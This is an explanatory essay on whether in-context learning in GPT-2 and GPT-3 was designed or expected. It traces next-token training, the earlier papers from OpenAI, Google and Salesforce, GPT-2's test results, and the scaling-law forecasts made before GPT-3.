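# In-context learning in GPT-2 and GPT-3: what was designed, what was expected and what was found

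## What in-context learning is, and what it means to say nobody designed it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in its input, without any change to the numbers that training set inside the model. For example, a user can type a few English words with their French translations, add a new English word and let the model continue the text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported early results of this kind from GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The ability became the main subject of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3, a much larger successor. OpenAI had trained both models only to predict text, which raises the question of where the ability came from and whether anyone intended it.

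### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. For any run of tokens, the model computes how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text s₁, …, sₙ gives the probability of the whole text:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

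The upright bar means "given". During training, a program runs real text through the model and looks up the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's loss. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The program then slightly shifts all the weights, which are the numbers inside the model (1.5 billion in GPT-2 and 175 billion in GPT-3), in the direction that lowers the average loss. This long first round of training on general text is called pre-training.

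The weights are the same for every user and every input. The context is the text that the model receives on one occasion, and the context window limits its length to 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3. The model keeps nothing from the context after that occasion.

When GPT-3 appeared, the most common way to adapt a language model to a particular task was fine-tuning. An engineer collected solved examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands according to Brown and colleagues, and trained the model further on them, which changed its weights. In-context learning skips this extra training. The model learns about the task only from the prompt, the part of the context that the user writes. Brown and colleagues classify tests of in-context learning by the number of demonstrations, or solved examples, in the prompt. A few-shot prompt has as many as fit in the context window, usually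 10 to 100. A one-shot prompt has one demonstration and a description of the task, and a zero-shot prompt has only the description.

These words can mislead readers of the older papers. Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" for any test that left the model's weights and architecture unchanged, even when the prompt contained solved examples. Brown and colleagues noted the ambiguity in a footnote and narrowed the term. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on In-context Learning* that "few-shot learning" also has an older, general sense in machine learning, which is adjusting a model's weights on a small number of examples.

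### A prompt with three word pairs

Take a prompt with three English words, their French equivalents, and a fourth word that lacks one:

    sea → mer
    cheese → fromage
    book → livre
    bread →

The model receives this as one string of tokens. Nothing marks the first three lines as examples or the last as a question, and the word "French" does not appear. The string goes through the network's layers once, in a forward pass, which computes probabilities for the next token without changing the weights. If the model has picked up the pattern, it gives a high probability to "pain" (French for "bread") or to the first piece of that word. A program outside the model then chooses a token, adds it to the string and runs the longer string through the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

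No step in this procedure changes the model's weights. If the right-hand column contained *mar*, *queso* and *libro* instead, the same weights should favour the Spanish "pan". Without the first three lines, "bread →" might continue with a price or a recipe. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) give a similar example, from French into English, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, and stress that the model adapts with no parameter update after training.

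It is less obvious what the model learns from the three pairs. None of them contains the French for "bread", so the model must have learned that in pre-training. Three pairs also don't fully specify how to translate. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) argues that a handful of translated sentences can still set a pre-trained model translating, because pre-training has given it strong habits of interpretation. On this account, the demonstrations only identify a task the model already knows, which is task recognition. The paper adds that models also seem capable of some "real learning" in context, where they infer a rule from a large space of possible rules rather than just selecting from a fixed set of skills. A prompt that pairs words with numbers using a private code would require this kind of learning.

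### The outer loop and the inner loop

Brown and colleagues describe the whole process as meta-learning, in which a slow outer loop of training shapes a system that then learns quickly in an inner loop. The outer loop is pre-training, where the weights shift a little at each step over 300 billion tokens and the model develops a broad set of skills and an ability to recognise patterns. Brown and colleagues call the inner loop "in-context learning". It runs inside the forward pass over a single text, where the model uses those skills to adapt to whatever task the text contains. They chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a task afresh in the inner loop or recognises one from training.

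The loops are connected because ordinary documents often repeat a small task several times, as a page of sums or a phrase list does. Radford and colleagues searched GPT-2's training text and found English and French side by side in running prose, including a man's remark that the word "perfume" sounds better as "parfum". A model that can use the first half of such a page will predict the second half better. The outer loop therefore favours any change to the weights that makes this possible, though nobody wrote a definition of a task into the training program.

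An engineer who wanted the inner loop could build it in directly, and Garg and colleagues did. They made up each training sequence from a fresh random function f, as a series x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. The loss measured how well the model predicted each f(xᵢ) from the pairs before it, averaged over every position:

average over i of ℓ( M(x₁, f(x₁), …, xᵢ), f(xᵢ) )

Here M is the model and ℓ is the squared error. Every training sequence is a set of few-shot problems, and the training program scores only the answers, so this model was designed to learn in context. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no such curriculum, and were trained on few-shot problems only where the collected text happened to contain them.

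### A narrow meaning and a broad one

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two current uses of "in-context learning". In the narrow sense, which goes back to the GPT-3 paper, a model does better at a task such as translation or arithmetic because the prompt contains demonstrations. In the broad sense, a model predicts tokens late in a text with lower loss than tokens near its beginning. Kaplan and colleagues had charted this drop in loss in 2020, and its size measures how much the model gets out of the context in general. Olsson and colleagues calculate it by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th and averaging over many texts.

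Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, define the term most broadly. In their view, any body of sequences in which context helps prediction in a non-trivial way elicits some kind of in-context learning, and learning from demonstrations is only a small part of it. Working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" counts. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, use a narrower definition that requires the model to acquire and apply new associations from its input.

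In-context learning in the broad sense follows almost directly from the training objective. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) write the loss on a text of length L as a sum over positions, c₁ + c₂ + … + c_L, where each term is the expected loss at that position given everything before it. No term can fall below the true uncertainty of the data at that position, so a model that reaches the minimum loss matches that uncertainty at every position. If the statistics of the data do not change with position, the uncertainty stays level or falls as the context grows, and the loss of a well-trained model must do the same.

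How much the loss falls with more context depends on the data. For flips of a biased coin, it does not fall at all, since earlier flips carry no information about later ones. For a sequence that never has two 1s in a row, it stops falling after one token of context. For other simple processes, it keeps falling slightly with every token. Riechers and colleagues trained small models on such sequences and found that the loss curves converged to the calculated ones. However, they limit their argument to text like the model's training data and leave open the question of how models use context on unfamiliar material.

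So the claim that nobody designed in-context learning is close to false if the term is meant broadly. Olsson and colleagues remark that using earlier text to predict later text is in some sense "just what a sequence model is designed to do". But a model's predictions could get steadily better between the 50th token and the 500th because it picks up a document's language, subject and names, and the model could still fail at the bread example. The claim has to be judged on the narrow meaning, and much less about that follows from the derivation.

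### The claim

The best-known version of the claim that nobody designed in-context learning comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani, Hudson and many colleagues at Stanford University (2021). "Foundation model" is their term for a model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many uses. They write that in-context learning came with the increase from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and they call it "an emergent property that was neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

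Bommasani and colleagues do not say who failed to anticipate the property. They present it as something GPT-3 permits, in contrast to GPT-2. But the only work they cite in the sentence is the GPT-3 paper, in which Brown and colleagues credit the GPT-2 paper with an earlier attempt at the same thing. They also describe a prompt as a description of the task in natural language, which is the zero-shot case and leaves out the demonstrations that gave the GPT-3 paper its title. Later retellings have gone further. In a 2022 blog post, Wladawsky-Berger quotes the sentence and then says that GPT-3's skill at programming and drafting legal documents caught "its creators by surprise", a claim about OpenAI's staff that Bommasani and colleagues had not made.

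The word "emergent" is also defined in more than one way. Bommasani and colleagues use it for behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, a reply to their report, prefers to define it as a qualitative change that results from a quantitative one, as when ice melts. Neither definition requires the behaviour to be surprising. People expect ice to melt, and a breeder may get exactly the trait he hoped for without constructing it. "Not trained for" and "not anticipated" are therefore separate claims that need separate evidence, and each can be divided further.

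### Four questions

In the plainest sense, the training objective did not include in-context learning, because next-token loss contains no term for tasks or demonstrations. Later researchers did add such training, because most pre-training data do not suit in-context learning. Dong and colleagues describe it as an optional "warmup" stage, which in some versions covers a broad range of tasks with several demonstrations each. In the GPT-2 paper, however, Radford and colleagues argue that the loss for a supervised task such as translation is ordinary next-token loss counted on only part of the sequence, such as the French part, so a model that predicted the whole sequence perfectly would also do the task perfectly. They concede that the practical problem is getting the loss anywhere near its minimum, and they report that in preliminary trials large models did learn tasks this way, though much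 more slowly than with explicit supervision.

Even with a neutral training objective, OpenAI could have chosen the data, architecture or context length to produce in-context learning. Radford and colleagues wrote that they wanted as large and varied a dataset as possible in order to collect natural demonstrations of tasks. The choice of context length is harder to interpret. The window grew from 512 tokens in OpenAI's first GPT model to 1,024 in GPT-2 and 2,048 in GPT-3. A longer window holds more demonstrations, but it also helps with predicting any long document.

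Developers' expectations of an ability can be more or less specific. They can expect that it will exist at all, that it will grow with model size, or that it will reach a certain level at a certain size. Radford and colleagues offered as "speculation" that a large enough language model would begin to infer and perform tasks demonstrated in text. Brown and colleagues called it "plausible" that in-context learning would improve strongly with scale. Neither group gave a figure in those passages.

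Finally, in-context learning may have surprised OpenAI's developers even though specialists in meta-learning had good reason to expect it. By 2016, those specialists had networks that learned new tasks through their activations alone, without changing their weights. It is also possible that measurements on smaller models already indicated the result and nobody had extrapolated from them.

### What can count as evidence

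Published tests show which abilities a model had by a given date. Dated documents and the recollections of the people involved are evidence of what those people expected, while earlier research on meta-learning is evidence of what an informed outsider could have known. Laboratory studies of small models can show which features of data or training produce in-context learning, and so whether anyone's choices mattered. Forecasts that researchers reconstruct afterwards from old measurements show what was predictable in principle, provided that the method does not rely on knowing the outcome.

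The papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 are weaker evidence of what OpenAI expected than they look, because authors write an introduction when they already have the results. By then they have every reason to present the idea that worked as the hypothesis and leave out the others, and they can do this without being dishonest. When Brown and colleagues write "we test this hypothesis", the sentence shows how they understood the experiment in May 2020, not what they would have predicted before the training run. The same caution applies with more force to Riechers and colleagues, who were writing five years after GPT-3 had displayed in-context learning when they called it a predictable result of next-token training.

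Decisions that had to be made before the results are better evidence of what researchers expected than statements written afterwards, because hindsight cannot have shaped those decisions. We can learn little for certain from the GPT-2 paper about what its authors expected of GPT-2, but it came out fifteen months before the GPT-3 paper, and five of its six authors also co-wrote the later paper. Whatever surprised those five about GPT-3, they had already published the idea that a language model might learn tasks from demonstrations in text.

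## The first observations: published tests up to GPT-2

GPT-2 built on four papers from 2017 and 2018, two by OpenAI researchers and the others by groups at Google and Salesforce. They showed that a model can acquire skills that nobody set out to teach it, and that a model can work out which task to do from a question in plain English. None of them tested a model on a prompt with solved examples. The GPT-2 paper of February 2019 combined their findings and added such prompts. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever co-wrote it and both earlier OpenAI papers.

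### Sentiment from predicting the next byte

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only training objective was to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. The network processed each review byte by byte and kept a running summary of it in 4,096 numbers.

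After training, the three researchers froze the network, ran labelled reviews through it and fitted a simple classifier to the 4,096 numbers. They then looked at which numbers the classifier relied on and found that one tracked sentiment almost by itself. A threshold on this number alone correctly sorted 92.30% of a set of film reviews into positive and negative, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When they held the number at a positive value during generation, the model produced favourable reviews, and at a negative value it mostly produced complaints.

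They chose product reviews as training text because they hoped to find sentiment somewhere in the network. But they did not know whether a low-level objective like predicting bytes would produce such a high-level concept, and they called it "an open question" why the model had isolated sentiment so cleanly. They suggested that it did so because sentiment helps to predict what comes next in a review. The GPT-2 paper later applied the same reasoning to whole tasks.

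The labelled examples went to a classifier outside the network, so this was not in-context learning. The result also depended heavily on the training text. The network did poorly on sentences from image captions, which are very different from product reviews. Radford and colleagues suggested training on a wider mix of datasets, which OpenAI did two years later with GPT-2.

### Translated names in a Wikipedia writer

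Liu, Saleh and colleagues at Google Brain trained models to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from the pages it cites and from search results (*Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, 2018). In one version, they joined the source text and the article into a single sequence, with a separator between them, and trained an ordinary language model on it. GPT-1 and GPT-2 have the same basic "decoder-only" design.

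When they read the output, they noticed what they called "an unexpected side-effect". The models had learned to translate names from English into other languages, though nobody had asked for this. For instance, an article about Rohit Viswanath gave his name in English, followed by the Hindi script in brackets. Wikipedia articles often open this way, so a model that can write a name in another script will predict them better.

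Liu and colleagues did not evaluate the translations systematically. They found that many were correct and many did not appear in the real Wikipedia article. Some were in the wrong language, which suggests that the models were not just copying them from the source pages.

This anecdote comes from a paper about something else, but it mattered at OpenAI. In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues mention earlier discoveries of unplanned skills, such as network cells that keep track of line width, and then describe the observation about names as "more inspirational to our work". So by the time they wrote about GPT-2, they knew that a model trained to produce text could learn some translation along the way. This had surprised Google's researchers in January 2018, but OpenAI's researchers could now look for it deliberately.

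### Tasks written as questions

In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce (2018) put ten language tasks into one format with a question, a context and an answer. The question indicated which task to perform. For translation, the question was "What is the translation from English to German?" and the context was the English sentence. For sentiment, the context was a film review and the question asked whether it was positive or negative. They trained one network on all ten tasks, with no task-specific parts. The network rarely seemed to confuse the tasks. In the answers they sampled, German words appeared only in response to the translation question.

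The training was fully supervised. Each of the ten tasks came with its own set of solved examples, as many as 840,000 for one task, and the loss counted only the words of the answer. McCann and colleagues expected that natural language questions would also let a model generalise "to completely new tasks through different but related task descriptions".

Their tests support a weaker version of that claim. One of the ten tasks was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a different dataset for the same task, the network scored 62% with no further training, compared with 87% after fine-tuning. It also correctly classified 82.1% of a set of Amazon reviews and 80.8% of a set of Yelp reviews, although the only reviews it had trained on were film reviews. Accuracy fell only slightly when the choices in the question were "happy" and "angry" instead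 of "positive" and "negative".

All of these tasks are similar to ones the network had trained on. The architecture also contributed to the success with new labels, because it can copy words from the question into the answer. McCann and colleagues fine-tuned the network for the tasks that really were new, which were translating into Czech and picking out the names of people and places.

In a 2023 Stanford lecture on the origins of in-context learning, the speaker names this paper as the earliest precedent for the modern idea. That is fair as far as instructions go, since people could now use ordinary sentences to switch one model between tasks. But the paper has nothing like the other half of in-context learning, in which the model works out a task from solved examples in its input.

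### A side experiment in the GPT-1 paper

Also in June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced OpenAI's first GPT model in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pre-trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it separately on each task. The fine-tuned models beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets.

They trained on books because long stretches of continuous text let a model learn to use information from far back. An alternative dataset of about the same size had its sentences shuffled, which they pointed out destroys this long-range structure. They clearly wanted a model that makes good use of its context, so they were designing for in-context learning in the broad sense. But they did not use the context to explain tasks to the model. They marked off the parts of an input, such as a document and a possible answer,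 with special symbols whose meaning the model had to learn in fine-tuning.

The researchers also tested the model without any fine-tuning, in four settings. According to a reader's notes on the paper, titled *GPT*, their hypothesis was that the model learns to perform many tasks "in order to improve its language modeling capability". They measured the model's performance at successive points in pre-training and found that it rose steadily. The Stanford lecturer describes the paper's prompting experiments as tentative and buried.

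They published the central idea of the GPT-2 paper eight months before that paper appeared. In 2018 the hypothesis was about skills that the weights acquire during pre-training, and it did not include the idea that a model could pick up a task from examples in its input.

### The argument for GPT-2

In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues begin by criticising existing systems as "narrow experts". Training one system on many tasks was a promising remedy, but the two most ambitious attempts, one of them by McCann and colleagues, had covered only 10 and 17 combinations of a dataset and an objective. For a system meant to handle new tasks, each combination is a single training example, and machine learning systems usually need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well. Building that many labelled datasets by hand would be very difficult, so Radford and colleagues wanted a source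 of tasks that nobody had to prepare.

They then describe the problem in terms of probability. A system that does one task has to estimate

p(output | input)

An English sentence as input might call for a translation, a summary or a judgement of its tone, so a system for many tasks has to estimate

p(output | input, task)

Engineers usually supplied the task through the design of the network, for example with a separate input and output module for each task, or through the training algorithm. Following McCann and colleagues, Radford and colleagues write it out as text. A translation example then becomes the sequence (translate to french, english text, french text). Since the task, the input and the output are now all parts of one string, the quantity the system needs is

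p(french text | translate to french, english text)

and any language model already computes this, because it is the probability of the end of a string given its beginning. In principle, then, no special machinery for tasks is necessary.

Real web pages do not come in neat sequences of this kind. Jason Weston had shown in 2016 that a system could learn to answer questions by predicting what a teacher would say in a dialogue, without any reward signal. Radford and colleagues found dialogue attractive but too restrictive, because the internet holds a vast amount of text that requires no interaction. Their "speculation" was that a language model with enough capacity will begin to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in text "in order to better predict" that text.

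Here, "demonstrates" can refer either to training text or to text in the model's context. On the first reading, the model sees many translated phrases during pre-training, and its weights come to encode how to translate. On the second, the model uses the translated phrases already on a page to continue translating, which is in-context learning in the narrow sense. Radford and colleagues do not separate the two, and their prediction covers both. Most of the paper fits the first reading better, including the hope in its abstract for systems that learn from "naturally occurring demonstrations".

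### A training set chosen for its demonstrations

Radford and colleagues chose their training data to fit this argument. Earlier language models had mostly trained on one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction, which was too narrow for this purpose. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was large enough, but much of it was unintelligible. Another group had dealt with this by keeping only the pages most similar to their target test. Radford and colleagues rejected that approach because they wanted "to avoid making assumptions about the tasks to be performed ahead of time".

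They used people's recommendations as a filter instead. They collected the pages behind every link on Reddit, a discussion site, that had earned at least three "karma", the site's points for posts that other users like. After cleaning, the collection, called WebText, contained slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. They excluded Wikipedia, because many test datasets draw on it, and pages that were not in English.

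Some French remained in English pages, and the paper prints six passages as examples of natural demonstrations of translation. In one, a writer admits he is not the cleverest man in the world, but adds "Je ne suis pas un imbecile [I'm not a fool]". In another, a news report quotes a Canadian politician's post, "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose", and uses the words "translates as" to introduce the English version, which is about lies leaving something behind. A third gives the phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" with its English meaning, "Patented without government warranty".

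Each of these passages contains one translation, usually with a cue such as "in French" or "translated to English". A model could learn from them what French words mean and how to respond to such cues. None of them lists several pairs in a row, the pattern that a few-shot prompt relies on. WebText must have contained many lists and tables, but Radford and colleagues showed none of them. They designed the dataset to teach many tasks, but there is no sign that they meant it to teach a model to learn from a series of examples.

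### The tests

Radford and colleagues trained four models, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on WebText and ran them on various standard tests without further training. They called the largest model GPT-2. Its results on the four main tasks appear below.

| Task | What the model received | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (CoQA) | A document, the conversation about it so far, and "A:" | 55 F1 | About 89 for humans |
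| Summarization (CNN and Daily Mail) | A news article and "TL;DR:" | 21.40 ROUGE | 20.98 for three random sentences |
| Translation, English to French | Pairs of the form "english sentence = french sentence", then a new sentence and "=" | 5 BLEU | Slightly higher for word-by-word substitution |
| Translation, French to English | Example pairs, then a new sentence | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 for the best system trained without translated pairs |
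| General knowledge (Natural Questions) | Questions with short answers, then a new question | 4.1% correct | 30 to 50% for systems that look answers up |

F1, ROUGE and BLEU all measure how far the model's words overlap with those of a reference answer, on scales that run to 100.

GPT-2's strongest result was in reading comprehension, where it matched or beat three of four baseline systems. The baselines had all trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-2 never used. Some of GPT-2's success came from simple rules, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document. About 15% of the news documents in the test were also in WebText, but Radford and colleagues estimate that the overlap added no more than about one point to the overall score.

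For summaries, they added "TL;DR:" after the article. It is internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", and people often write it before a short version of a long post. The first three sentences GPT-2 then generated served as the summary. The results read like summaries but often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. When Radford and colleagues left out "TL;DR:", the average score fell by 6.4 points to 15.03, well below the score for picking three sentences at random. The Stanford lecturer recalls finding the effect so hard to believe that he first assumed OpenAI had specially trained the model to summarize when it saw "TL;DR:".

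GPT-2 attempted the translations but did them badly. In one French test sentence, a man's free hernia operation would allow him to work again. In GPT-2's English version, someone has promised him an "operation gratuity", which "would not allow him to travel". The English is fluent and roughly on topic, but the outcome is reversed. When translating into French, GPT-2 produced recognisable French that often drifted into repetition. It was far better at writing English than French, which is why it scored much higher when translating into English.

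On general knowledge, the largest model answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest, which did no better than a baseline that gives the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-2's confidence was a fair guide to whether its answers were right, and its accuracy was 63.1% on the 1% of questions where it was most confident. According to a footnote, Radford tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14 right, plus three more that he thought he should have got right.

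The paper also has tests that gave the model no task description. On LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage, and GPT-2 got 52.66% right. Most of its wrong answers were reasonable ways to continue the sentence but could not have ended it. The input did not indicate that the sentence had to end with the next word. Radford and colleagues raised the score to 63.24% by excluding very common words from the answers, a fix they made outside the model. A solved example or two might have conveyed the same constraint, but the paper reports no such test.

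### Example pairs under the name "zero-shot"

Radford and colleagues call all of these tests zero-shot. By the definitions in the GPT-3 paper, the translation and general-knowledge tests were few-shot, because the prompts contained several solved examples. Summarization was zero-shot in both senses. Reading comprehension is harder to classify, because the prompt had no separate solved example but did include earlier questions and answers from a conversation about the document. In one sample from the GPT-2 paper, eight answered questions about an Olympic torch relay come before the one that GPT-2 has to answer.

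The older label, "zero-shot", was reasonable in 2019, when the important contrast was still with fine-tuning. McCann and colleagues had already used it for running their network on a new dataset without training on it. But the label makes the few-shot tests easy to miss. A reader who searches the GPT-2 paper for "few-shot" could conclude that the idea first appeared with GPT-3, although OpenAI had already published two such tests.

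Those tests show that GPT-2 could continue a task from a prompt that contained examples, but not how much the examples helped. Radford and colleagues do not say how many example pairs they used, and they give no scores for translation or general knowledge without the pairs. They also did not vary the number of pairs, as other researchers later did with GPT-2. They varied only the size of the model throughout. The drop in the summarization score is the paper's only measure of how much a cue in the prompt helped, and that cue was a kind of instruction rather than an example.

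This leaves several explanations open for the translation scores. The pairs may have indicated that French should follow English, which a plain instruction could also have done. They may have indicated where a translation should end. Or GPT-2 may have learned something about translating from them, though its context window has room for very little French compared with the training data. Radford and colleagues seem to have had the first explanation in mind. They say they included the pairs to help GPT-2 "infer that this is the desired task", and the answered questions to help it pick up the short style of the answers, both of which are forms of task recognition. The fluent but inaccurate translations also fit that account, since GPT-2 evidently recognized the task but lacked the skill to do it well. But a run without the pairs would have been much better evidence and would have taken little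 extra work.

### What surprised the authors, and what they planned next

Radford and colleagues describe GPT-2's translation ability as a surprise, because they had removed pages in other languages from WebText. To check how much remained, they ran a language detector on the dataset and found only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 500 times less than other researchers had typically used to train translation systems without translated pairs. In their conclusion, they also refer more generally to the "surprising amount of tasks" that such models begin to perform.

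The GPT-2 researchers were surprised by how little French text the model needed to learn to translate. They had already hypothesized that a language model would pick up tasks from text, and the translated names from Google and their own GPT-1 tests supported this. They also show no surprise that a model could use example pairs in its input, which they introduce in half a sentence as a practical way to get it to translate. They must have thought it at least possible that GPT-2 would follow the pattern, or they wouldn't have included the pairs. We can't tell from this how confident they were, or how many other prompts they had tried first.

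They did not treat the technique as a major discovery, either. They wrote that GPT-2's performance without fine-tuning was "still far from use-able" for practical purposes, and that on many other tasks it was probably no better than chance. They regarded these scores as a baseline and said it was unclear how much fine-tuning could raise them. They planned to fine-tune GPT-2 next on McCann and colleagues' ten tasks and on GLUE, another collection of language tests. This was partly in response to Google's BERT, a model that reads text in both directions at once and had done very well after fine-tuning. They wanted to know whether GPT-2's extra size and data could make up for reading in only one direction. They called learning tasks without supervision a promising area for more research, but did not propose any experiment with more examples in the prompt.

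## Documents and recollections: what OpenAI expected before training GPT-3

Radford and colleagues ended the GPT-2 paper with a plan to fine-tune the model. Over the next fifteen months, OpenAI trained a model more than a hundred times larger and tested it without fine-tuning. The people who approved the expense might have expected lower loss, better learning from examples in the prompt, or a particular skill such as arithmetic. By January 2020, OpenAI had measurements that bore directly on loss, but predicting the other two took more guesswork.

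### A formula for the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied how a language model's loss depends on the model's size, its training data and the computation used to train it. All ten authors later co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI's web page for the work, *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), is dated January 23, four months before the GPT-3 paper.

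They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on an enlarged version of WebText. When a model had plenty of data and trained until its loss levelled off, the loss followed a simple formula, or scaling law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The constants N_c and α come from fitting the formula to the measurements. N_c is about 8.8 × 10¹³ and depends on details such as the vocabulary. The exponent α is about 0.076 and determines how fast the loss falls as N grows. Doubling N reduces the loss by about 5%, because 2^−0.076 is about 0.95.

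GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, which is nearly seven doublings. The constant N_c cancels when one loss is divided by the other:

L(175 billion) / L(1.5 billion) = (1.5 / 175)^0.076 ≈ 0.70

The formula therefore predicts a loss about 30% lower for the larger model, 1.60 compared with 2.30 for the smaller one. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the token that actually comes next, and a loss of 1.60 to a probability of 20%.

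This is only a guide to what OpenAI could have expected, because OpenAI stopped training GPT-3 before its loss levelled off. Kaplan and colleagues had found that, with a fixed amount of computation, it is better to train a very large model and stop while its loss is still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach. Brown and colleagues followed this advice and trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. For example, a version of GPT-3 with about 3 billion parameters took roughly as much computation to train as RoBERTa-Large, which is almost ten times smaller.

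The forecast was precise but risky. It extended the trend to a model more than a hundred times larger than any Kaplan and colleagues had measured. They had no theory of why the formula worked, and they admitted that this made it hard to know when to trust it. They also knew that the formula had to fail at some size, because text is partly unpredictable, so the loss can never reach zero.

The researchers estimated where the trend would fail by extending two of their formulas until they contradicted each other. One predicted the loss from the total computation, and the other gave the lowest loss that a limited amount of data could support. At around 10¹² parameters and a loss of about 1.7, the first formula began to predict a lower loss than the second allowed. The researchers warned that these figures were highly uncertain and that the model size could be wrong by a factor of ten in either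 direction. Since 10¹² parameters is less than six times GPT-3's size, the trend could have broken down before reaching GPT-3. The loss of 1.60 calculated above is already below their estimate of 1.7.

### Why the formula could not identify a task

OpenAI could not have worked out what GPT-3 would be able to do even from a perfect forecast of its loss. The loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens have little to do with any task a user might set. If one token in a thousand completes a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on those tokens drops from about 4.6 to 0.1, but this lowers the average loss by only 0.0045. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss can vary by about 0.02 between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, so a model could become good at arithmetic without any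 visible change in the loss curve.

A model's loss could also fall without any improvement on the tasks people care about, because the model has become slightly better at many small things, such as guessing names and punctuation.

Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem themselves, writing that it would be important to find out whether lower loss leads to better performance on relevant tasks. They compared the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which specific technologies are behind it. Similarly, they wrote, smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". People who read this in January 2020 had reason to expect surprises from a larger model, but no way to predict what they would be.

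They did check that the improvement was not specific to pages that Reddit users liked. Loss on books, Wikipedia and raw web pages fell in parallel with loss on the enlarged WebText. This was an encouraging sign of general improvement, although it was still a measurement of loss.

The upward curves in the GPT-2 paper were the main evidence from OpenAI's own models that lower loss went with better task performance. Other researchers were more pessimistic about the trend in task scores. Brown and colleagues cite critics who noted that doubling the size of the best model had added only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. The critics concluded that making models and datasets larger by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

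### Larger models gained more from earlier text

The scaling paper also contains a measurement much closer to in-context learning. Its main formula uses the loss averaged over a window of 1,024 tokens, but in an appendix Kaplan and colleagues plotted the loss at each position in the window. For a model of any given size, the loss fell as a power of the position, quickly over the first few tokens and more slowly afterwards.

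Loss fell more steeply for larger models, which improved faster over the early tokens and reached a lower loss by the 1,024th. The researchers suggested that larger models are "more efficient at detecting patterns with less contextual information". At the first token, where there is no context to use, loss no longer improved steadily with model size.

Kaplan and colleagues compared Transformers, the design behind the GPT models, with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. LSTMs did as well as Transformers on tokens early in the window but fell behind on later ones, so the Transformer's advantage came from its use of more distant text. They also trained Transformers on windows of only eight tokens. On very early tokens, even fairly small models of this kind could beat the largest models trained on 1,024-token windows, because they could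 use all their capacity for short contexts. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that much larger models trained on long contexts should improve further.

GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2, and its context window, at 2,048 tokens, was twice as long. Brown and colleagues give no reason for the window's length when they describe the architecture.

These curves measure in-context learning in the broad sense. The test texts were ordinary documents with no solved examples added, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote about recognising patterns but did not mention few-shot prompts. The results gave OpenAI a reason to think that a larger model would make better use of a prompt, but did not show whether it would pick up a task from ten examples.

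### The hypothesis and the credits in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues give their reasons for training GPT-3 in the introduction to their paper. They write that language models had grown from about 100 million parameters to 17 billion in the preceding years, and that each increase had brought better text, better results on tasks, or both. They add that loss falls smoothly with scale and correlates well with performance on many tasks. They argue that in-context learning requires a model to absorb many skills into its weights, so it is "plausible" that this ability would improve just as strongly with scale. They present GPT-3 as a test of this hypothesis.

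Every premise of the argument was available before the training run, so OpenAI's researchers could have reasoned this way in advance. The argument is also quite modest, because its last step concerns how many skills the weights can hold. Holding more skills would help a model to recognise a familiar task but not necessarily to infer an unfamiliar rule. Oddly, the researchers cite the scaling paper here only for the overall loss, when its curves of loss by token position would have supported the hypothesis more directly.

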